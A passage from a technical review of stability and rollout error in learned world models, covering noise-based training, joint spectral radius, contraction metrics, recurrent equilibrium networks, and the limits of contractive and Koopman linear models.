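On 18 control tasks with position and velocity readings, the penalised agent scored 17.7% more than DreamerV3 after a million steps, with the same settings for every task. On the six harder locomotion tasks, the gain was 34.6%. Both averages depend heavily on one task, Hopper Hop, where DreamerV3 scored 82 with a standard deviation of 79 and the penalised agent scored 197. Leaving that task out reduces the gains to 10.4% and 13.3%, and the median gain over all 18 tasks is about 7%. The penalised agent scored lower on only one task, by 4%. Because Sonigra and Kumar trained both agents themselves under matching conditions, these results are firmer evidence than a comparison with published curves. With camera images, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Training took about 1.5 times as long in the default setting, although they attribute part of that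 to variation between machines and give 1.2 to 1.3 times as typical.

These results do not establish contraction. A rollout has no observations, so a second network predicts the random variables. The penalty affects that network only indirectly, because training pulls its predictions towards those of the first. The recurrent update of the memory has no penalty. Sonigra and Kumar found that the penalty made the probabilities change less under small input perturbations, and in several cases this also held for the second network. They did not show a growth factor below 1. Keeping the penalty strong throughout training did worse than letting it fade. Similarly, the most contractive model in the radius sweep was not the best.

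### Training on longer rollouts

Bhand and Joshi studied a more common remedy, training the model on its own multi-step predictions. Their consistency loss rolls out the transition from an encoded state and sums the squared distances to the encoded true states after 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps. A weight λ scales this loss relative to the reconstruction and one-step prediction losses. They asked whether raising λ makes the transition contract.

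They used the same statistic as in the pendulum experiment described earlier, the 95th percentile of the factor by which the distance between two latent states changes over 20 steps. They computed it from 240 random pairs of held-out states. A value below 1 means that at least 95% of the sampled pairs ended no farther apart than they started.

On Moving-MNIST, a synthetic video dataset of drifting handwritten digits, the statistic fell from 4.96 at λ = 0 to 1.01 at λ = 0.8, averaged over six training runs. Growth per step therefore fell from about 8% to almost none. The error after 20 steps halved, from 0.365 to 0.177. The statistic ended slightly below 1 in four of the six runs, with a low of 0.96.

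The prediction error had already reached 0.177 at λ = 0.2, where the statistic was 1.04 and no run was below 1. Between λ = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, the statistic varied between 1.01 and 1.12 while the error stayed the same. Most of the benefit therefore came from moving away from strong expansion, and crossing 1 did not improve accuracy further.

The effect did not carry over to systems with actions, or to real video:

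- On the pendulum, the statistic fell only from the top to the bottom of the range given earlier, 2.5 to 1.7.
- On the cart-pole it stayed near 3 at every weight, although the prediction error dropped.
- On KTH, a set of real video clips of people moving, it fell from 3.32 to 1.54 at the highest weight, and no run went below 1.

This makes sense because the consistency loss rewards a model for following the encoded trajectories, not for contracting. If two real trajectories separate, a model that follows them must separate them too. The size of the latent state also mattered. With 16 coordinates, Moving-MNIST models averaged 0.91 without any consistency loss, but with 128 coordinates they never got below 1.

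Bhand and Joshi also compared the loss with spectral normalisation, the cap on a weight matrix's norm from the previous section. On Moving-MNIST the two gave nearly the same statistic, 1.04 for the loss and 1.05 for spectral normalisation. One probable reason spectral normalisation did not push it clearly below 1 is that the transition adds a learned change to the current state. Capping the network that computes the change does not affect the current state, which is passed on with a factor of exactly 1.

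Finally, a planner used the pendulum models to compare 32 random ten-step action sequences each time and kept the best one. The average return was −713 at λ = 0, −756 at λ = 0.8 and −768 at λ = 1.2, where values nearer zero are better. The most expansive model gave the best average return, although the differences are no larger than the spread between runs at λ = 0 (62 points). With one-step errors this small, reducing expansion did not improve planning over ten steps.

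### Training with noise

Another approach is to train the model to predict the correct next state from a disturbed input. Amplifying the disturbance increases the loss, so training favours transitions that damp it. This requires no special architecture or weight bounds.

Liao and colleagues built this into VAMO, their learned simulator of fluid flow. Its encoder returns a probability distribution over latent fields instead of a single field, and its transition adds random noise to its prediction. The noise varies smoothly across space, and small networks set its strength according to the current state. A further loss term pulls the transition's predicted distribution towards the encoded distribution of the true next state. At inference, the simulator encodes the initial condition once, then repeatedly applies the average transition without noise.

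Their bound on the rollout error still depends on the transition's Lipschitz constant, as in the Lyapunov argument, and training with noise does not force that constant below 1. It implicitly encourages stability, but only in the regions and directions that the noise covers.

In one test, Liao and colleagues used the one-dimensional Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction. They trained the models on trajectories up to time 1.5 and rolled them out to time 10, or 100 steps. The numbers are relative errors, averaged over density, pressure and velocity, for three sizes of the simulated domain.

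| Model | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in physical space | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| The same, with generic noise | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.076 |
| Latent model without noise | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.060 |
| VAMO | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

VAMO's error was 19% to 26% lower than that of the latent model without noise. At a domain size of 20, the latent model without noise had an average relative error of 1.07, larger than the signal. Its density error was 0.54, compared with 0.02 for VAMO. Generic noise made almost no difference. However, the model with generic noise has no latent state, so the table does not separate the effect of smooth noise from the effect of adding noise in a latent space.

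Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) directly measured expansion in a driving model. In *SomniNWM*, they trained OmniNWM to generate video from six car-mounted cameras, with each new clip continuing from the previous one. During training they added noise to the preceding frames, varying its strength separately by frame and by camera to imitate drift over time and disagreement between views. They scored the results with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower for better video. At 17 frames the scores were close, at 26.8 without noise and 23.6 with it. At 201 frames the score was 387 without noise, 179 with unstructured noise and 25 with noise that varied by frame and camera.

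To test whether the model had become contractive, they added random noise to its input and divided the resulting change in the output by the size of the noise. Over 150 validation sequences, this ratio averaged about 1.08 for the model trained without noise and about 0.94 for the model trained with it. They conclude that the true data act as an attractor, a set of states that disturbed rollouts return to, and that errors therefore stay bounded.

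Noise does not always have this effect. Bhand and Joshi injected noise into the transitions of their Moving-MNIST models to mimic the unpredictability that actions bring. Over 50 training runs at λ = 0.8, the 20-step expansion rose steadily with the noise level η, roughly as 1.23 + 1.82η. The two studies differ in architecture, where the noise enters and which expansion they measure, so neither result is a general rule about noise.

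### Average growth and worst-case growth

A ratio of 0.94 averaged over random disturbances does not bound the error of a rollout. For example, suppose a linear transition J on 64 latent coordinates shrinks 63 of them by 10% per step and doubles the last. By the averaging formula of Sonigra and Kumar, the average of |Ju|² over random directions u is (63 × 0.81 + 4)/64 ≈ 0.86, so the average growth factor is at most 0.93. This transition looks contractive by the measure used for OmniNWM, but its spectral radius is 2.

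A random error of length 1 has a component of about an eighth along the coordinate that doubles at each step. The whole error is shorter after one step, but after ten steps that component has grown to about 128, while the rest has shrunk to a third. Applying the transition repeatedly turns an error towards the direction that grows fastest, which is the effect that power iteration uses to estimate a matrix's norm. An error that has been through several steps of a rollout is therefore not equally likely to point in any direction, as a fresh random disturbance is.

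Bhand and Joshi's statistic is less likely to mislead, because it follows pairs for 20 steps and reports a high percentile instead of a mean. It still ignores the worst 5% of pairs, and it depends on how far apart the pairs start. In the earlier example z' = tanh(2z), two states close to zero end up almost a hundred times farther apart, but two states at 3 and −3 end about 1.9 apart after 20 steps, a ratio of 0.32. Random pairs usually lie far apart, while rollout errors start small, so the statistic can miss their growth. Bhand and Joshi state that a value below 1 does not certify contraction.

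A worst-case bound needs the largest value of ‖J‖ over every state and action the model can encounter. That value is easy to find for the core of Koopman Dreamer, because J is the same capped matrix everywhere. Li, Ma and colleagues call enforcing such a bound on a deep network computationally intractable.

Sonigra and Kumar still argue for local averages, because the largest stretch of a network may occur at inputs that never arise in practice, and capping it everywhere can restrict the model for no benefit. That argument is reasonable for a video generator that continues recorded scenes, but weaker for a planner, because model exploitation can steer the planner's rollouts into states that no validation set contains.

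## Transitions that depend on the state or the action

The guarantees for a linear transition require a single fixed matrix A and actions that only add to the latent state. Many real systems do not behave this way. Turning a car's steering wheel moves the car sideways only if it is rolling, and the effect grows with speed. To capture such effects, Koopman Dreamer and other models multiply the state by the action, so the matrix that acts on the state changes from step to step. Rollouts can then grow without bound even if each of these matrices passes a stability check on its own.

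### Two actions that are harmless on their own

Suppose a model has two possible actions, each with its own matrix:

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Both matrices have spectral radius 0, and applying either one twice sends every state to zero. But if the actions alternate, the latent state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), growing fourfold every two steps and more than a thousandfold in ten. The pair of matrices in the discussion of norm caps grew in the same way with spectral radius 0.5, and even a radius of 0, the smallest possible, does not prevent this growth.

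Each matrix shrinks some weighted length, as every Schur stable matrix does. If the second coordinate counts a hundred times as much as the first, A₁ has norm 0.02 but A₂ has norm 200. No single length shrinks under both matrices, because it would then also shrink under any sequence of them.

The same thing can happen when the action varies continuously. Take one action a between −1 and 1 and the transition

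z' = 0.9·[[0, 1 + a], [1 − a, 0]]·z

This transition matrix is a fixed matrix plus the action a times another fixed matrix, the simplest kind of state-action product. Its spectral radius is 0.9·√(1 − a²), which never exceeds 0.9, so the state decays under any constant action. But alternating between a = 1 and a = −1 multiplies the state (0, 1) by 3.24 every two steps. A planner that samples random action sequences will sometimes alternate this way, and so will a policy with jerky actions.

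### The joint spectral radius

The right measure of growth for a set of matrices is the joint spectral radius, which Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced in the early 1960s. Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions*, define it as follows. For each length k, take the largest norm of any product of k matrices from the set, repeats allowed, and then its k-th root. The joint spectral radius is the limit of these roots as k grows. *On the differentiability of the value function of switched linear systems* (2025) uses an equivalent definition, the infimum of the rates r for which a single constant C satisfies

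|z_k| ≤ C·r^k·|z₀|

for every start and every sequence of matrices. With one matrix, both definitions reduce to the ordinary spectral radius.

The joint spectral radius of A₁ and A₂ is 2. Each matrix has norm at most 2, so any product of k of them has norm at most 2^k, and the alternating product reaches this bound.

The state tends to zero under every sequence of the matrices if and only if their joint spectral radius is below 1. Ahmadi and colleagues recall that this is also equivalent to stability when each step may use any weighted average of the matrices. In a model with a state-action product, the matrix for any action is an average of the matrices at the extreme actions, so with six motors, each limited to a range, checking the 64 combinations of extreme settings covers every action. The equivalence also means that if any average has a spectral radius above 1, some sequence of the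 original matrices makes the state grow. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, give two matrices of spectral radius 0.5, [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0.5]], whose average has spectral radius 1.25.

Computing the joint spectral radius is hard. Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether it is at most 1. Lower bounds are easy, since the radius of any product of k matrices, raised to the power 1/k, is one. For an upper bound, the standard tool is a single Lyapunov function for all the matrices. If some positive definite P and some γ above 1 satisfy

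γ²·AᵢᵀPAᵢ ≼ P for every i

If a single positive definite matrix P satisfies γ²AᵢᵀPAᵢ ≼ P for every transition matrix Aᵢ and some γ > 1 (≼ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite), then V(z) = zᵀPz shrinks by at least a factor of γ² at every step, whichever matrix acts, and the joint spectral radius is at most 1/γ. For a fixed γ the condition is linear in P, so a convex solver can search for P.

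A model can be stable under every action sequence even if no shared quadratic function exists, so a failed search for one does not show that the model is unstable. In n dimensions, the best bound from a shared quadratic function can exceed the true joint spectral radius by a factor of up to √n, which is about 23 for 512 latent coordinates. Ahmadi and colleagues get better bounds by using several functions. For example, each action i can have its own function Vᵢ, which applies just after that action. The model is stable if Vᵢ(Aᵢz) ≤ Vⱼ(z) with some margin for all pairs i and j, because the value then decreases at every step of any action sequence.

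A norm cap is the special case P = I. It requires no search for P, but it excludes models that are stable only in some other weighted norm.

### When the state chooses the matrix

The matrix can also depend on the latent state, so that z' = A(z)z. Suppose A(z) is A₁ whenever the second coordinate is larger in absolute value than the first, and A₂ otherwise. From (0, 1) the rollout is again (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, now without any actions. The growth does not require an abrupt switch. The matrix

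A(z) = 1.8·[[0, w], [1 − w, 0]], with w = z₂²/(z₁² + z₂²)

varies smoothly away from the origin and has radius at most 0.9 at every state. From (0, 1) the state still grows by a factor of 1.8 per step.

A joint spectral radius below 1 for the set of all matrices A(z) would rule out this growth, since every rollout is one of the possible sequences. But it would not prove that the model contracts. Two rollouts in different places use different matrices, so their gap e = z − y follows

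e' = A(z)e + (A(z) − A(y))y

and the second term can be large however small the first is. A shrinking Lyapunov function for the state is not enough to control gaps between states. Manchester and colleagues use the double pendulum as an illustration. Its energy never increases, so its motion stays bounded, yet after a large initial swing it moves chaotically, and nearby starts soon diverge.

Small gaps evolve according to the Jacobian J(z), which includes the effect of the changing matrix. In the smooth example at the state (1, 1), the matrix A(z) has radius 0.9, but the Jacobian is [[−0.9, 1.8], [1.8, −0.9]], with eigenvalues 0.9 and −2.7, so a small gap can grow there. This suggests a simple test for a nonlinear transition, which is whether its Jacobian has a spectral radius below 1 at every state.

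### The discrete Markus–Yamabe problem

Joseph LaSalle proposed this condition as a possible guarantee that every trajectory converges to the fixed point of a map. Whether it is sufficient is known as the discrete Markus–Yamabe problem, after a similar conjecture about differential equations. According to *Discrete Symmetric Planar Dynamics* (Alarcón, Castro and Labouriau, 2014), the condition guarantees convergence in one dimension, where it forces any two states closer together, and in two dimensions for polynomial maps, but it fails for some rational maps in two dimensions and has counterexamples in higher dimensions.

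Wiesław Szlenk found a particularly clear counterexample in the plane, which Alarcón, Castro and Labouriau (2012), in *A local but not global attractor for a Zn-symmetric map*, analyse:

F(x, y) = k·(−y³, x³)/(1 + x² + y²), with k between 1 and about 1.155

Every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has an absolute value below k·√3/2. For k = 1.1 this limit is 0.953, so the map passes the test everywhere with a margin of almost 5%. Near the origin the map is almost cubic, and small states shrink quickly. But the point (√10, 0), about (3.16, 0), moves to (0, 3.16), (−3.16, 0), (0, −3.16) and then back to the start. Rollouts that start farther out diverge. From (3.2, 0), the distance to the origin grows at every step, eventually by nearly 10% per step.

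The cause is the same as for the two alternating matrices. The Jacobian is [[0, 0], [1.18, 0]] at (3.16, 0) and [[0, −1.18], [0, 0]] at the next point of the cycle. Both have spectral radius 0, but each stretches gaps in the direction that the other produces. A small outward gap grows by a factor of 1.95 over the four steps of the cycle. The failure does not depend on finely tuned coefficients. Alarcón and colleagues prove that a map with a small added rotation still has a cycle of period four, and that its eigenvalues all remain below 1 in absolute value.

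A second counterexample resembles a model that an engineer might actually fit, one that predicts the next sensor reading from the last two. Gasull and Mañosa (2018), in *Periodic orbits of discrete and continuous dynamical systems via Poincaré-Miranda theorem*, study the map

F(x, y) = (y, −bx + 2b/(1 + y²)²)

where x is the older reading and y the newer one. They prove that for b between about 0.883 and 0.933 it passes the eigenvalue test everywhere and still has a cycle of period three. At b = 0.9 the readings in one such cycle are about −0.10, 0.24 and 1.70. The readings always stay bounded here, because b is below 1 and the last term is at most 2b. The model nevertheless fails to forget its starting state. Starts near the fixed point at 0.55 settle there, while starts near the cycle go round it forever.

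### Contraction metrics

A cap below 1 on the Jacobian's norm does guarantee contraction. If ‖J(z)‖ ≤ κ < 1 everywhere, integrating the Jacobian along the straight line between two states shows that the transition shrinks their distance to at most κ times its previous value. The same argument works in any fixed weighted norm, so a single P that serves as a Lyapunov function for all the Jacobians also proves contraction.

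A fixed weighted length is still more than the proof needs, because the weights can vary with the state. A contraction metric is a positive definite matrix M(z) for each latent state z, which measures a small displacement v at z by √(vᵀM(z)v). Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, give the condition for discrete time:

J(z)ᵀM(f(z))J(z) ≼ γ·M(z) for every z, with γ between 0 and 1

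The left side of the inequality measures the displacement after one step, using the weights at the new state f(z), and the right side measures the displacement before the step, using the weights at z. Checking only the eigenvalues doesn't link consecutive states in this way. A Jacobian with spectral radius below 1 shrinks displacements under some measure of length, but that measure can differ from one step to the next. If the transition also depends on an action, the inequality must hold for every action too.

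The proof also needs fixed positive limits on the metric, so suppose that M(z) always lies between μ·I and L·I.

1. Take two latent states and join them by a curve. Add up the lengths of its small pieces, each measured with the local M. Call the length of the shortest such curve (strictly, the infimum) the distance d between the two states.
2. Apply the transition to the whole curve. Each small displacement v becomes J(z)v, and the inequality shrinks its squared length to at most γ times the old value. The length of the curve therefore shrinks to at most √γ times its old value.
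3. The new curve joins the two new states, so their distance d is at most √γ times the old distance. After k steps it is at most γ^(k/2) times the original distance.
4. The limits on M imply that d lies between √μ and √L times the ordinary distance. The ordinary distance after k steps is therefore at most √(L/μ)·γ^(k/2) times its initial value.

Boffi and colleagues also allow a disturbance at every step and obtain an incremental form of input-to-state stability. If no disturbance exceeds ε, the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories due to the disturbances is at most √(L/μ)·ε/(1 − √γ). With L/μ = 100 and √γ = 0.95, this limit is 200 times the one-step error ε, compared with 20 times for a model that contracts at the same rate in ordinary distance.

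Conversely, according to *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis*, any system whose trajectories all converge to one another exponentially has such a metric. Szlenk's map cannot have one because of its four-step cycle. The state and the weights both return to their starting values after four steps, so a metric would force the product of the four Jacobians to have a spectral radius below 1, but the radius is 1.95.

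Contraction does not require a fixed point, which suits robots that are always moving. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) illustrates this with the differential equation dx/dt = −x + e^t. Its solutions all grow without limit, but the gap between any two shrinks exponentially.

If the weights vary with the state, an action that only adds to the latent state can weaken the contraction guarantee. It doesn't change the Jacobian, but it changes the next state, and so which weights apply there. Boffi and colleagues show that if the weights change by at most L_M per unit of distance, the Jacobian's norm is at most L_f, and the action moves the state by at most W, then the contraction rate γ rises by at most L_f²·L_M·W/μ. For γ = 0.9, L_f = 1, L_M = 0.5 and μ = 1, the guarantee holds only if W is below 0.2. If the weights are constant, L_M is zero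 and additive actions of any size don't change the contraction rate.

Checking the inequality at many sampled states doesn't cover the states in between. The expansion factors measured in the previous section have the same limitation. A guarantee at every state and action requires a transition whose structure reduces the inequality to a finite condition on its weights.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

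Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed such a structure. Leaving out constant terms, the transition is

z' = Az + B₁w + B₂a

w = σ(v), v = C₁z + D₁₁w + D₁₂a

The vector w holds the outputs of the network's neurons, v holds their inputs, and σ is an activation function such as tanh. Because w appears on both sides of the second line, the program has to solve that equation at every step. The solution is an equilibrium, hence the name. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the program can compute them in order. An ordinary deep network is a special case.

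Contraction follows from the fact that tanh, ReLU and other common activations have slopes between 0 and 1 (after rescaling if necessary). Δ denotes the gap between two rollouts with the same actions.

1. The action terms cancel, so Δz' = AΔz + B₁Δw and Δv = C₁Δz + D₁₁Δw.
2. For each neuron, Δw has the same sign as Δv and is no larger. The product (Δv − Δw)·Δw is therefore never negative. Weight these products by positive numbers λᵢ, one per neuron, and call their sum G.
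3. Let V(Δz) = ΔzᵀPΔz for a positive definite P. Revay and colleagues require that V(Δz') < V(Δz) − 2G for all values of Δz and Δw that are not both zero. Each term is quadratic in Δz and Δw, so this is a single matrix inequality in the weights, P and the λᵢ.
4. Since G is never negative, V shrinks at every step, for any states and any actions.

The proof depends on the activation function only through G. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves the same step for any nonlinearity whose changes satisfy a quadratic inequality of this type, and gives an explicit factor by which V shrinks.

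The matrix inequality is less conservative than adding up norms. In the one-dimensional model z' = 0.3z − 1.2·tanh(z), the two terms have Lipschitz constants 0.3 and 1.2. These add up to 1.5, which is above 1 and so doesn't prove contraction. But the terms have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the slope stays between −0.9 and 0.3 and the model is a contraction. The matrix inequality proves this because it holds with P = 1 and λ = 1.2.

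Revay and colleagues build the condition into the parameters using the same construction that underlies Fan and colleagues' formula for Schur stable matrices. They form XᵀX + εI from a free matrix X and divide it into nine blocks instead of four, using the extra blocks for the neurons' weights. Every choice of X gives a contracting model. The weights B₂ and D₁₂ on the actions remain free because they do not affect contraction.

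The guarantee requires extra parameters. In a test on vibration recordings from an F-16 fighter, Revay and colleagues gave each model about 118,000 parameters. This was enough for 340 neurons in an ordinary recurrent network, but only 75 latent coordinates and 150 neurons in the equilibrium network, where X alone has 90,000 entries.

### Overshoot and rate

Revay and colleagues define a model as contracting if the gap between any two rollouts with the same inputs satisfies

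|gap after k steps| ≤ K·α^k·|initial gap|

for some K and some α below 1. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, call α the contraction rate and K, which is at least 1, the overshoot. The rate sets how fast gaps eventually shrink, and the overshoot limits how much they can grow first. For a metric proof, K is √(L/μ).

The definition allows any finite overshoot. Recurrent equilibrium networks include all stable linear models, and therefore also the 39-fold amplifier [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]]. Its smallest possible overshoot depends on the rate that one wants to claim:

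| Rate α | Smallest overshoot K |
|---|---|
| 0.905 | about 740 |
| 0.95 | about 76 |
| 0.99 | about 43 |

"Contracting by construction" rules out unlimited growth but still allows transient growth. After training, an engineer can bound this overshoot by the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

Unlike the overshoot, the rate can be chosen in advance. Revay and colleagues give a version of the matrix inequality with a chosen rate, and they allow values above 1 for models that should expand slowly. The rate applies to V, a squared length, so a value of 0.9 guarantees that distances shrink to at most about 0.95 times their previous value at each step.

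All of this uses a constant P, which weights length the same way at every state. Some contracting systems need weights that vary with the state, and the design cannot represent those systems exactly. Manchester and colleagues point to related methods that let the metric depend on the state.

### The error bound of Koopman Dreamer

Koopman Dreamer contains no such device for its whole transition. The capped core A is only one of four terms in the update of its memory vector h:

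h' = clip(Ah + Ba + β·W₀[(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂a)] + Cs)

Li and colleagues derive the growth factor ρ(A) + L by comparing this rollout with a reference trajectory that uses the same actions.

1. The clip has a slope of at most 1, so it never widens a gap and the proof can ignore it.
2. The term Ba is the same in both trajectories and cancels.
3. The core is normal, so it multiplies the gap by at most its spectral radius ρ(A).
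4. The product term responds to a gap in h with a Lipschitz constant L. For a given range of actions, L is at most β·‖W₀‖·‖W₁‖ times the largest absolute entry of W₂a.
5. The difference between the random variables s in the two trajectories, and the model's own one-step error, add an amount δ.

Together these steps give

gap' ≤ (ρ(A) + L)·gap + δ

This is the recursion from the Lyapunov argument with κ = ρ(A) + L. If the core's radius ρ(A) is 0.95 and L is 0.1, then κ is 1.05 and the bound grows without limit. Li and colleagues call their proposition "a local rollout-error result under the stated assumptions, not a global stability guarantee".

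A κ of 1.05 does not prove that the model expands, because the worst cases of the two terms need not coincide. Suppose a pair of coordinates has radius 0.95 and the product term adds 0.1·a·h, with the action held at a = 1. If the core doesn't rotate the pair, the growth factor is exactly 1.05. If the core turns the pair by 90° at each step, the two contributions are at right angles and the factor is √(0.95² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.955, although ρ(A) + L is still 1.05.

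An engineer can get a tighter bound than that sum by combining the core and the product term into one matrix for each action, A + β·W₀·diag(W₂a)·W₁, and taking its norm. This norm is a convex function of the action, so it is largest at one of the extreme actions, and with three action components there are only eight to check. If all eight norms are below 1, the memory update contracts for every action in the range. If the Euclidean norm fails this test, a weighted norm may pass, but the weighting must be diagonal because the clip acts on each coordinate separately and can increase lengths measured with a general weighting.

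This check does not cover the sampling of the discrete variables s. The model samples them from probabilities that depend on h, so an arbitrarily small difference in h between two rollouts can change one of them and move the next h by an amount that does not shrink with that difference. Two rollouts with the same actions and the same random draws therefore need not converge, however small ρ(A) + L is.

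The second effect comes from the policy, which in imagination chooses its actions from the latent state. Two rollouts that start apart therefore also take different actions, and Ba no longer cancels. Li and colleagues show that the error then gains a term (‖B‖ + L_a) times the difference between the actions, where L_a measures how strongly the product term responds to the action. If the policy changes its action by at most p for each unit of difference in the latent state, the growth factor in the bound becomes ρ(A) + L + (‖B‖ + L_a)·p. A cap on A does not limit the added part, (‖B‖ + L_a)·p. A good policy may bring the two rollouts together by steering both states towards the same target, but in a bound made of norms this correction still adds to the growth factor.

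## Dynamics that a contractive model cannot reproduce

The rollout bounds so far take the one-step error ε as given and show that contraction keeps it from compounding. For many real systems, however, ε cannot be small, because no contracting transition can reproduce their dynamics. Examples include a pole falling away from upright, a door that stays wherever someone leaves it, and a heart that keeps beating.

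### A single resting point

Suppose a transition f has no inputs and each step shrinks the distance between any two latent states to at most κ < 1 times its previous value. The distance can be weighted or come from a contraction metric.

1. Start a rollout at any state z₀ and let s be the distance from z₀ to z₁. The rollout from z₁ is the same rollout one step ahead, so contraction puts z_k and z_{k+1} at most κ^k·s apart.
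2. All steps after the k-th therefore add up to at most κ^k·s/(1 − κ), which tends to zero, so the rollout converges to some state z*.
3. Since f is continuous, z* is a resting point, meaning that f(z*) = z*.
4. The distance from any other rollout to z* shrinks by κ per step. Every rollout ends at z*, and no second resting point exists.

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a contractive model under constant input has exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory converges to it. The model therefore cannot have two stable positions, because two resting states would stay the same distance apart forever. It also cannot reproduce a self-sustained cycle, because two states a quarter of a period apart would keep circling without converging. Chaotic motion is bounded, but nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, so a contractive model cannot reproduce it either.

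Actions relax this restriction because each constant action can have its own resting point. The model can therefore represent a robot joint that different motor commands hold at different angles. If the actions repeat every T steps, the map over T steps is also contracting, and every rollout settles into a cycle of period T. This lets the model represent a walking robot whose controller sends periodic commands. It still cannot represent a door that stays open or shut, because rollouts starting from the two positions converge under the same actions.

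The triangle inequality gives a lower bound on the one-step error of such a system. Suppose the encoder places the open and shut doors a distance d apart. The real door stays put, so the one-step errors e₁ and e₂ at the two positions satisfy d ≤ e₁ + κd + e₂, which means they sum to at least (1 − κ)d. With κ = 0.95 and d = 1, at least one of them must be 0.025 or more. An error of that size is easy to overlook, but it recurs at every step in the same direction. Both rollouts converge to z*, so at least one ends up wrong by d/2 or more. Raising κ to 0.99 lowers the 0.025 minimum to 0.005, but the rollouts still merge, only more slowly.

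### Two resting positions in a linear model

Koopman models run into trouble here even without a cap. Consider the equation

dx/dt = x − x³

The system has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Trajectories that start at positive values converge to 1, and those that start at negative values converge to −1. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable and separates these two sets of starting values.

Suppose a continuous encoder φ turned this system into a finite-dimensional linear one exactly. A trajectory that starts just to the right of 0 settles at 1, and one that starts just to the left settles at −1. Their latent states start close together and stay bounded because x stays between −1 and 1. In a linear system, the gap between two bounded trajectories never exceeds a fixed multiple of its initial size, so φ(1) and φ(−1) differ by at most that multiple of the initial gap. Starting both trajectories closer to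 0 makes the initial gap as small as we like, so φ must map both resting positions to the same latent state, φ(1) = φ(−1).

A limit set is what a trajectory approaches in the long run, such as a resting point or a cycle. In *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) consider a connected region in which all trajectories stay bounded and there are at most countably many limit sets. They prove that any continuous encoder from such a region into a finite-dimensional linear system maps all the limit sets to the same set. The theorem covers the damped Duffing oscillator, which has two stable resting points, and the Van der Pol oscillator, which has an unstable resting point inside a stable cycle.

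For an equation similar to the one above, Liu and colleagues construct a one-to-one encoder into a linear system with two coordinates, but the encoder is discontinuous at the resting points. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, so they cannot represent this encoder exactly.

Three encoders for dx/dt = x − x³ show what each choice gives up.

| Encoder | Latent dynamics | What goes wrong |
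|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | y stays at 0 | x is lost entirely |
| y = x⁻² − 1 | dy/dt = −2y | x and −x share a value; no value at 0 |
| y = x/√\|1 − x²\| | dy/dt = y | no value at −1 and 1 |

The second encoder, from Liu and colleagues, gives a stable linear model that predicts how far x is from its resting point but not which side of 0 it is on. The third encoder, from *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025), outputs a value that keeps the sign of x and grows exponentially. Up to a sign, the second encoder's output is one divided by the square of the third's, and squaring removes the sign of x.

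Dabholkar and Barak trained neural networks to find such growing features, because these features equal zero exactly on the boundary between two basins of attraction (the sets of starting states that lead to each stable state). They located this boundary in a recurrent network with 64 units, then computed a small push that would move the network from one memory state to the other. A cap on the spectral radius excludes the growing feature, which is the most direct linear way to predict which stable state the system will reach.

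This obstacle does not apply to a model confined to one basin. Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023), in *Linearizability of flows by embeddings*, prove that a continuous one-to-one encoder can always map the basin of a stable resting point into a finite-dimensional linear system. If a connected state space extends beyond that basin, no such encoder covers all of it. The latent coordinates also grow without bound near the basin's edge. In the example, y = x⁻² − 1 rises from 0 at x = 1 to 99 at x = 0.1 and 9,999 at x = 0.01.

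Liu and colleagues' result also depends on the requirement that trajectories stay bounded. In *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) construct smooth systems in the plane that have several isolated resting points and an exact, smooth, one-to-one linear model. Some trajectories of these systems escape to infinity, and the linear model in the basic example has a mode that grows like e^t. A cap on growth would exclude that model too. They also note that no such model exists for a system with two or more stable resting points.

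### Cycles need undamped modes

A linear model can represent some self-sustained cycles if it has modes that never decay. Liu and colleagues give a system in the plane whose trajectories, except the one at the origin, all spiral onto the unit circle. Their encoder has three outputs. Two give the state's direction from the origin and rotate at constant speed. The third, |x|⁻² − 1, measures the distance from the circle and decays. The encoder is continuous and one-to-one everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined.

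The rotating pair has eigenvalues on the unit circle, so the cycle can persist when the spectral radius is capped at 1 but decays under any lower cap. Koopman Dreamer caps the spectral radius at 0.95 on the control benchmarks, so its linear core cannot sustain a cycle by itself.

A finite-dimensional linear model cannot reproduce chaotic motion exactly, even if it has undamped modes. Kvalheim and Arathoon show that a continuous one-to-one encoder can make the dynamics on a bounded, closed set of trajectories linear only if the motion there amounts to a combination of steady rotations. Steady rotations do not pull nearby states apart exponentially, as chaos does.

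Training cannot get around these results. Liu and colleagues consider any fixed continuous encoder that separates two limit sets in a system covered by their theorem. For such an encoder, no linear transition fits the encoded data with zero error if the sampling interval is short enough and the samples cover the region densely enough. The one-step loss therefore favours encoders that merge the two limit sets, while a reconstruction loss favours keeping them apart, and the trained model is a compromise between the two.

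### When a stable model can be exact

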